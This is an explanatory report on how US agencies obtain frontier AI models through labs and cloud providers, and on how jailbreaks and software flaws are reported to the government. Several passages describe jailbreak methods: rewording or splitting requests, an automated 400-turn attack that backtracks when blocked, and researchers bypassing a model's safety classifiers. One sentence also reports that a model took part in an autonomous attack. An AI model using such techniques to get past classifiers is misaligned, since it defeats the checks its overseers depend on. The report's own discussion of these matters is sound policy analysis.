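# Government access to frontier AI models, and how AI labs and cloud providers share security findings with agencies such as CISA

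## The agencies, the companies and the two kinds of security finding

US government agencies use many of the same commercial AI models as businesses and private citizens, and a few agencies also use models that the public cannot get. The companies that build and host these models report security weaknesses to the government, some in ordinary software and some in the models' own protections. Both the agencies' access and the companies' reporting became matters of national policy in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic built a model so good at breaking into software that the company declined to offer it to the public.

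### Who does what

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The companies that develop these models are usually called labs, and they include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cloud providers rent out computing power and host models for customers. The large ones are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud. Customers can often reach the same model by several routes. For example, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was holding back from general release, and offered approved organizations access through Anthropic's own service and all three clouds.

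Some companies both build and host AI models. Google does, and so does Microsoft, which develops its own models and hosts Anthropic's. Amazon also hosts Anthropic's models, and its researchers have tested them for weaknesses, so a cloud provider can both resell a lab's models and inspect them.

Government agencies buy frontier AI models, test them, receive security findings about them and, in some cases, can restrict them. No single agency does all of this. The president divided much of the work in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

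The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal agencies and critical infrastructure such as power, water and banking. Under the order, it issues binding directives on defending civilian federal systems. It also helps agencies, states and infrastructure operators, including small ones such as rural hospitals and community banks, get AI security tools.

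The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified US systems. Its director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to be "covered frontier models", the order's term for models that call for special handling. NSA's two missions can conflict when someone finds a new software weakness, because intelligence officers may want to use it while defenders want it fixed.

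The Commerce Department has two roles that are awkward to combine. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests commercial models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's primary point of contact in the government. The longer name follows the federal government's decision to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Most documents from 2026 use the older name, CAISI. In May NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

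Commerce also applies export controls, which are legally binding. Executive Order 14409 specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days after the order, Commerce used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, as ITPro reported in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Commerce is therefore both a voluntary testing partner and a regulator for the labs that deal with it.

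Treasury is a less obvious participant, but the order has its secretary set up a clearinghouse for software weaknesses, which the government announced in July as Gold Eagle. The choice of Treasury may reflect worry about banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell separately cautioned financial executives about Mythos, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity*. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. The order requires other officials to consult the Director on CISA's directives, the clearinghouse and the threshold for covered models, but it doesn't put the Director in charge of any of them.

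### Software flaws and jailbreaks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of that flaw.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches of the data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but did not check the start. An attacker could send a false starting number far enough from the real one to make the system's arithmetic overflow. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry in an internal list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. Anyone able to connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly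 this way. Anthropic reported the flaw to OpenBSD's maintainers, who patched it.

Most software flaws have an owner who can change the code and release a fix. They also have an established reporting route, coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. The security field has had scoring systems for judging which flaws are urgent for two decades, as Resilient Cyber's newsletter *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). None of this guarantees a quick fix. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

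A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what goes in and out, and monitoring for misuse. A model might refuse, for instance, to encrypt the files on another person's server, the central step in a ransom attack. A user jailbreaks it by rewording the request, or breaking it into harmless-looking pieces, until it complies. Anthropic automated this process in an internal test. A program spent 400 turns of conversation trying to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and it backed up or started over whenever the model blocked it. Some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server.

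A jailbreak also has an owner, in the sense that the lab controls the model. But it concerns how the model behaves across an endless variety of requests, and there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. A lab can block a particular technique almost every time. After Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of the two models under export controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model completely immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

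The industry also had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity in mid-2026. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that developers had no common standard for which findings to treat first and governments had none for when to act. Anthropic had an interest in arguing this, because it had just spent more than two weeks under export controls over a jailbreak that it considered minor. But the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, also found in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that there were no widely accepted criteria even for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defense.

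The two kinds of finding are easy to confuse because one report can contain both. Amazon's researchers used a jailbreak to make Fable 5 point out software flaws. Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak, while the software's maintainers had to fix the flaws.

### Why access became a security question

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so a model that reads code well enough to help defenders will also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. Its ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

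An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox web browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times. Users also needed less skill than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

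These are a lab's tests of its own product, and they don't show how often real attackers would succeed against defended systems. GAO, which has no product to sell, also says more generally that AI helps defenders detect flaws in source code and increases the speed and scale of attacks. One of its examples is a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to run a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords.

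Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on who gets the tool first. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers expect the same of language models in the long run, but say attackers could gain more in the short run if labs release the models carelessly. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a person still has to do the hard work of turning a fuzzer's crashes into an exploit, while Mythos Preview could write exploits as well as find flaws.

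To give defenders a head start, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, through a program called Project Glasswing (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). The company's warning about the model caused panic among executives and government officials, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would be short. A government agency that got such a model late could leave its own systems exposed for longer.

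Findings are also dual use. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published flaw report or from the patch that fixes the flaw. A list of unpatched flaws in widely used software is even more dangerous, so it matters who receives one and when.

### Mythos, Fable and the classifiers between them

Restricting a whole model keeps it from everyone who wants it for harmless work. In June 2026 Anthropic tried using safety classifiers instead. These are separate, smaller AI systems that check what users ask a model and what the model produces. If a classifier detects a potentially harmful request, it stops the main model from answering. In Fable 5 the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. A flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

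Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, ranging from ordinary debugging to plainly destructive work such as ransomware. Between these extremes is work that both security professionals and criminals do routinely, such as writing exploits or breaking into company networks. Anthropic says the difference is context, meaning who is doing the work and who authorized it. Because a chat request seldom proves either, Anthropic's classifiers block such work for the general public, along with some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic lifts the block for organizations it has vetted.

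Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two names for the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. Mythos 5 replaced an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

| Name | Announced | Who could use it at first | Cybersecurity safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | Project Glasswing partners | Access limited to approved organizations |
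| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | Project Glasswing partners | Lifted for those partners |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | The general public | Strict classifiers |

Anthropic caused some of the confusion. It calls Fable 5 a "Mythos-class" model, but the term refers to a level of ability, not the restricted product. It also planned a version for biologists with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on, which its launch announcement called Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Mythos 5 as Fable without strict biological or cyber safeguards. The two do share a model, but this description slightly oversimplifies the safeguards, which Anthropic lifts by field and by user.

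A jailbreak of Fable matters because the model is shared. The public product has the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users, but safeguards block access to them. A broad enough jailbreak would make those abilities available to anyone, though a narrow one might release very little.

Anthropic has kept the pairing through later versions. According to its *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Anthropic did change how the two differ, by letting every Fable 5.1 user search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 had allowed only in part. The current pair dates from November 9, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the Mythos version.

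### Models going in, findings going back

Agencies get access to models in three ways. The simplest is to buy access to a commercial model, often one hosted by a cloud provider. A few agencies get models or settings that aren't available to the public. Agencies also receive models for testing before release. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may voluntarily give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

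Who receives a security finding depends on its type. A software flaw goes first to the people who maintain the software, and the order's clearinghouse is meant to check such flaws and help decide which need patching first. A jailbreak goes to the lab. Since June 30, Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that agencies can test them. Several of the experts GAO consulted said that insufficient data sharing is a key challenge for defenders who use AI.

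The two flows affect each other. An agency with a strong model can find flaws by itself and then has to decide whom to tell. A finding can also interrupt the supply of models. When the June export controls took effect, Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

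## How an agency uses a commercial model through a cloud provider

An agency employee can use a commercial model without dealing with the lab that built it. A cloud provider keeps a copy of the model in its own data centers, and the agency's software sends questions there and gets answers back. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this service as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft sells Microsoft Foundry, and Google Cloud's equivalent has long been called Vertex AI. AWS and Microsoft also run separate regions for government work, called AWS GovCloud and Azure Government.

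### One request, there and back

Suppose a benefits officer asks an office assistant program to summarize a case file. The program sends the request and the file as a prompt to Bedrock in GovCloud. Bedrock checks that the agency's account may use the chosen model and that the agency's data-storage settings meet the model's requirements. If either check fails, Bedrock returns an error. Otherwise, the model runs and Bedrock returns its output to the program, which shows it to the officer.

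The model runs on machines that AWS controls. According to AWS's data protection guide, the Bedrock team owns and operates a separate account for each lab's models in each region. The lab delivers the model, and AWS makes its own copy of the software needed to run it. After that, the lab cannot access the account, its logs, or customers' prompts and outputs. For one GovCloud product, the assistant Amazon Quick, AWS (2026) also promises that questions, uploaded documents and results never leave GovCloud.

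Depending on the model, someone may read the exchange afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 can run on Bedrock with nothing stored. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days. The rules for Anthropic's Fable models are stricter and changed during 2026.

When Fable 5 came out in June, AWS's *Data retention* guide required customers to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. AWS had rewritten the guide by October, and it now keeps the data for the same period and passes none of it to Anthropic, although Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated systems scan all stored traffic from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and AWS staff may read what a classifier flags.

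This matters most to security teams. When an analyst asks Fable about a weakness in the agency's own software, the prompt is the kind that a cybersecurity classifier is designed to flag. Someone at AWS could therefore read about an unpatched flaw in a government system.

An agency's administrators can require zero storage of its traffic across the whole organization, but Bedrock will then block Fable, so the agency must use a weaker model. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a program from AWS and Anthropic, lets eligible customers use Fable with zero storage through December 31, 2026. After that date, AWS will retain their traffic for up to 30 days, and it plans to let them hold the encryption keys and supply the storage themselves.

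Agencies that signed up in June should also check their old settings. AWS says the original permission to share data with labs no longer causes any sharing, but it stays in place until the customer changes it. AWS warns that services can vary by region, so its general guide may not be accurate in every detail for GovCloud.

### The same model on a different cloud

On Microsoft's cloud, the lab's role depends on whose model the agency picks. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and states that OpenAI receives no prompts or outputs. An automated system looks for patterns of misuse, and authorized Microsoft employees can read what it flags after a manager approves the request. Some customers can apply to have the related data storage and human review turned off. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that some of the monitoring features are not turned on in Azure Government, and that customers there are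 responsible for reasonable technical measures of their own.

Claude works differently in Foundry. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic operates the service even when it runs on Microsoft's servers, and that Anthropic can review content its safety systems flag. That content stays stored on Azure, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. An earlier InfoQ report (2026) read Microsoft's documentation to mean that flagged prompts could leave Azure for Anthropic's review, and quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, would not allow Claude through Foundry.

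On Foundry, Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure and come only in a "global" version. The option that keeps processing inside the United States covers some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, which are less capable. An agency that buys Fable through Microsoft therefore exposes more to Anthropic than one that buys it through Bedrock, though both deal with and pay a cloud provider.

Who operates Claude on AWS depends on the product. AWS (2026) offers it both through Bedrock and through "Claude Platform on AWS", which Anthropic operates. Google is both the lab and the host for its own Gemini models, so an agency using Gemini has to rely on its contract and on Google's internal controls to keep prompts away from the people who develop the model.

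The agency should keep its own records. Anthropic recommends that Foundry customers keep logs of at least the past 30 days of activity, and Microsoft supplies tools for storing and searching requests and responses. If an employee leaks data through a model, or the model gives harmful advice, the agency's log may be the only full record, because the host may have stored nothing.

### Approval to use the service

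The agency needs two approvals before the benefits officer can use the model. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses a cloud service on behalf of the whole government. The agency then decides whether to use that service in its own systems, a decision known as an authority to operate. People confuse the two so often that FedRAMP now issues "certifications" instead of "authorizations", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains.

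The same overhaul replaced FedRAMP's Low, Moderate and High impact levels with Classes A to D. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, matches Classes B, C and D to the old levels and describes Class A as a new starting class. But FedRAMP tells agencies not to treat the classes and levels as equivalent. An impact level describes how much harm a failure could do to the agency, while a class describes how much evidence the cloud provider has promised to supply about its service. Class D therefore does not guarantee better security than Class B, and FedRAMP notes that some providers with excellent security choose a low class to keep prices down.

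Under rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in preview in May, an agency must still complete its own authorization before it uses a cloud service in a federal system. It must start from the evidence FedRAMP already holds, and it can't add security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. This spares cloud providers a fresh audit by every agency. Because FedRAMP looks at the security of the cloud service, the agency can't learn from that evidence whether a model gives accurate answers or resists jailbreaks.

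Certification also requires cloud providers to send security information to the government. They must file quarterly reports that include recent incidents and the vulnerabilities they have decided to accept. They used to have an hour to report any security incident. They now have 15 minutes to report a serious incident in a Class D service and one business day to report a minor one in a Class A or B service. These reports go to FedRAMP and the affected agencies, and they cover the cloud service. Flaws that a model finds in other organizations' software are reported through a different process.

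Providers must also give 30 business days' notice of a "transformative" change, one that introduces substantial new security risks. For a smaller, "adaptive" change, they can notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing it. The provider decides which category applies, so how quickly a new model reaches agencies may depend partly on how the provider classifies the update.

The new rules took effect on July 4, 2026 for services certified under 20x, FedRAMP's newer process, and will apply to existing certifications from January 1, 2027. Until then, announcements mix the old and new terms.

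The Department of War rates cloud services on a separate scale of impact levels. AIS, a technology consultancy, describes Level 4 as covering sensitive but unclassified information, such as details of military logistics, and Level 5 as covering more sensitive material tied directly to military operations. Level 6 covers information classified as Secret. Microsoft's OpenAI service reached Level 6 in 2025, which completed its approval at every government classification level, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025).

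### Which models agencies can get

A model can be available in a government region before it has approval for sensitive work. AWS put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 into GovCloud in May 2026, telling agencies in a newsletter that the wider choice would reduce their dependence on one vendor. The approvals came about a month later (AWS, *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Claude had received the same approvals a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025).

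The announcements for the newest models are less clear. AWS offered Fable 5.1 in GovCloud on September 1, the day Anthropic released it, but AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026) gives no FedRAMP or defense level for it. The announcement describes the customers as "regulated industry" and does not mention agencies. It also calls Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", Anthropic's label for models with extra rules on data retention and access. This label is unrelated to the "covered frontier models" of Executive Order 14409.

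OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies both directly from OpenAI and through Microsoft's government cloud. OpenAI sells them through ChatGPT Enterprise, which has FedRAMP authorization, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). The article also reports that one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack only weeks before. Microsoft announced the models for its government cloud in September on its *Azure Government* blog. For classified work, Microsoft offers an older model, GPT-5.2, according to a company notice in D365Hub's *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure*.

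| Model | Where agencies can use it | Announced status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models of the time | Bedrock in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, Impact Levels 4 and 5 | June 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | Azure's Secret and Top Secret clouds | Available | January 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT models, including GPT-5.4 | Bedrock in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, Impact Levels 4 and 5 | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Bedrock in GovCloud | Available | August 2026 |
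| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | ChatGPT Enterprise | Available in a FedRAMP-authorized product | August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Bedrock in GovCloud | Available, no approval level given | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Foundry in Azure Government | Available | September 2026 |

"Available" in the table means only that the host offers the model in that region. An agency with sensitive data would still have to confirm that the host's approval covers the model, and then issue its own authority to operate.

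### Buying a model and the rules on using it

An agency can buy through a government-wide agreement, a cloud marketplace or a contract with the lab. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates the government-wide agreements. In August 2025 it announced deals offering agencies OpenAI's and Anthropic's business products for $1, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents per agency. These prices made it easy to start, but agencies could learn little from them about what the service would cost once their staff depended on it.

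An agency that buys a model through a cloud marketplace pays for it on its existing cloud bill. For Claude in Foundry, the agency accepts the marketplace's terms when it first sets up the model, and Microsoft then bills the agency monthly for its use. A direct contract with the lab gives the agency more room to negotiate terms. The Department of War awarded direct agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

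The White House Office of Management and Budget set the basic rules for civilian use in two memos of April 2025. The memo on use, M-25-21, requires agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. These requirements may not apply if our benefits officer only wants a summary, but they would if the model's output largely determined who gets benefits.

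The memo on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, partly through contract terms that let them move their data and models elsewhere. It also bars vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. A December 2025 memo requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The April memos exempt national security systems, so they did not apply to the biggest dispute over terms of use.

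Agencies' reported use of AI grew rapidly from 2023 to 2024. The Government Accountability Office compared the inventories of 11 agencies in a July 2025 report and found that their AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110 over that period. Uses of generative AI, the kind that includes chatbots, rose from 32 to 282. These figures are now old, and they count projects rather than people or requests, so a small pilot counts the same as a tool for a whole department.

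Some later projects were very large. The Department of Health and Human Services gave its staff access to ChatGPT in September 2025. In December, the Department of War opened GenAI.mil, a service for its military and civilian personnel, with Gemini as the first model.

The technology ministry of the Canadian province of Alberta used Claude to find and fix security flaws in the government's own software. The team scanned 466 million lines of code in 20 hours, according to Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with Opus and Sonnet models that any business could buy.

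The ministry built 50 specialized agents, programs that use the model to work through tasks on their own, and tried them on 1,280 applications (Asokan, 2026, *Canadian Province Deploys Claude To Scan 400 Million+ Lines Of Code*). Some of the agents wrote repair plans. According to HTN (2026), the system worked through roughly 95 security controls on each pass, and the province now plans to combine 185 old applications into 16 reusable ones. Because Alberta was examining its own systems, it could often go straight from finding a flaw to repairing it.

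The province's release, AWNA's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI*, describes the result as the first complete picture of the health and security of the province's systems, and credits tools from Google as well as Anthropic. Both the ministry and Anthropic have reason to present the project well. The agents covered the code impressively fast, but how much they improved security depends on how many of the reported flaws were real, how many they missed, and whether the repairs held up. The widely reported 95% cut in the time and cost of finding flaws was a target.

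### Whose terms govern

An agency that buys access to a model through a cloud provider must still follow the lab's rules. Bedrock's abuse detection looks for violations of both AWS's terms and the labs' terms, and AWS can suspend a customer who breaks either. A cloud provider can therefore help a lab enforce limits on how its model is used. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of War fought over whether a lab should be able to set such limits for the military.

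Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to agree, but Anthropic refused on February 26. These details come from a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

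Hegseth announced on February 27 that he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and made the formal determination on March 3. On March 6, his department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most. The government also told other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

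According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the department argues that it should not have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. This argument has some force, because commanders can't easily plan around a tool if a private company decides which lawful missions it may support, and contractors could build the same tool into systems that the department depends on.

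Anthropic accepts that a customer can go elsewhere, but it objects to the Pentagon's label. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that a September appeals ruling for the government gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

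Two courts have reached opposite results on related measures. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order permanently blocked the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

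On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government on a parallel designation, which the department had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude's presence in the department's systems was a security risk covered by the act, whether the department or its contractors put it there.

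Neither ruling forces the Pentagon to buy a model on terms it dislikes, but they differ over what else it may do to a company that refuses to change those terms. CCIA, a computer industry trade association, calls the appeals ruling troubling and argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk. If an openly stated contract term is enough, other vendors have to consider which of their own terms might qualify. The problem is more immediate for contractors, and lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

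On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little basis for a forecast. For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands, and the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

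### When access stops

The lab, the cloud provider and the government can each cut off access to a model, sometimes with very little warning. The department's order gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. InfoQ (2026) reported that customers on Bedrock had had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for only three days when the June export controls led Anthropic to withdraw them. Anthropic, which could not see into AWS's accounts, asked AWS to revoke access for all users, and AWS did so.

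AWS can also suspend a customer's access to one model or all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or fails to answer questions about suspected misuse. Microsoft can limit access after severe or repeated abuse. Labs regularly retire old models, which forces an agency to test and approve a replacement.

The simplest precaution is to have a second model ready on the same cloud. GovCloud offers models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and AWS says customers can compare them without redesigning their applications. The June suspension left Opus 4.8 and all of Bedrock's other models running, so an agency could have moved its work to one of those. If the agency lost access to AWS itself, it would need an approved account with another host, such as Azure Government or OpenAI, which both offer GPT-5.6.

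Switching takes more than selecting a new option in a menu, even when the model stays the same. Claude can run code and use Anthropic's file-storage feature on Anthropic's servers but not on Microsoft's, so a program that relies on either feature will get an error after moving to Microsoft's servers. A different lab's model may also interpret the same instructions differently, so the agency has to repeat its tests.

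An agency can do much of this work in advance. It can avoid features that only one host supports, and keep its prompts, logs and test questions in its own systems. It can regularly run those questions on a backup model that already has the necessary approvals, and make sure its contract includes the right to move its data. This takes staff time and money, so an agency may reasonably do it only for services it could not go without for a few weeks. Even then, the backup may be a weaker model, especially if the agency loses access to the strongest one on the market.

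## Agencies' access to models withheld from the public

The best model for finding software flaws may be one that its lab withholds from the public. The lab then has to choose who gets access, verify applicants' identities, and limit how they use the model. Anthropic's Mythos models are the main example, and federal agencies got access to them unevenly. CISA received Mythos Preview about seven weeks after the press reported that NSA was already using it.

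### How Project Glasswing chose its partners

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave its Mythos Preview model to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, but offered up to $100 million in usage credits. None of the named partners was a government agency. At least two federal bodies did have access, however, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

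On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, health care and communications. It picked organizations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

Giving software makers access to Mythos through Glasswing is a sensible way to ration it. When a software maker fixes a flaw, all its customers benefit, so a rural hospital can gain without using Mythos itself. The method works less well for government agencies, which run a lot of old, custom-built software that nobody else uses. Software companies in the program have no reason to scan it for them.

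### What an applicant has to prove

For its first six months, Glasswing ran alongside Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the cybersecurity safeguards on weaker models for vetted professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access on October 6, all of which include Mythos. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, describes the change as a merger of the two programs and says that Mythos 5.1 had previously been open only to some vetted US organizations.

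| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

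The lowest tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is fairly easy to enter. An independent researcher needs a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of the work. An organization must supply its registration details and attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). It must also replace its API keys, the codes that let software connect to the model, at least every seven days.

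Organizations in the higher tiers must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and phishing-resistant logins. These measures protect against an attacker who steals an approved user's access, which may be easier than getting approved.

Anthropic requires red teams, which attack an organization's systems to test them, to document their work. A government red team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its skill through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Unlike a government team, a company's in-house team must also prove that the company has a serious security program, for instance with an audit certificate.

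The US government also helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access, though Anthropic does not name the agencies involved. Running a power grid or a bank is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access.

Some safeguards still apply after approval. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference and damage in the physical world. It warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work. It also keeps the biology safeguards in place and normally requires data retention to look for misuse.

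By default, an approved organization may work only on its own code, products and infrastructure, and it needs separate approval to do security work for customers. This rule fits government poorly. A company can usually tell whether it is working on its own systems or for a customer, but CISA's job is to protect other agencies, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would count those agencies' code as CISA's own. Agencies that got Mythos earlier may have negotiated different terms.

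### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began with a wider group of users. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing.

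OpenAI compared three levels of access using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The standard model would not write an exploit for the flaw. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote one, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run it against a live website and suggested safer checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live attack and confirmed on a test server that it worked.

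GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable. Anthropic, by contrast, was withholding its most capable model, Mythos Preview. OpenAI's program seemed generous partly because the company had less to withhold.

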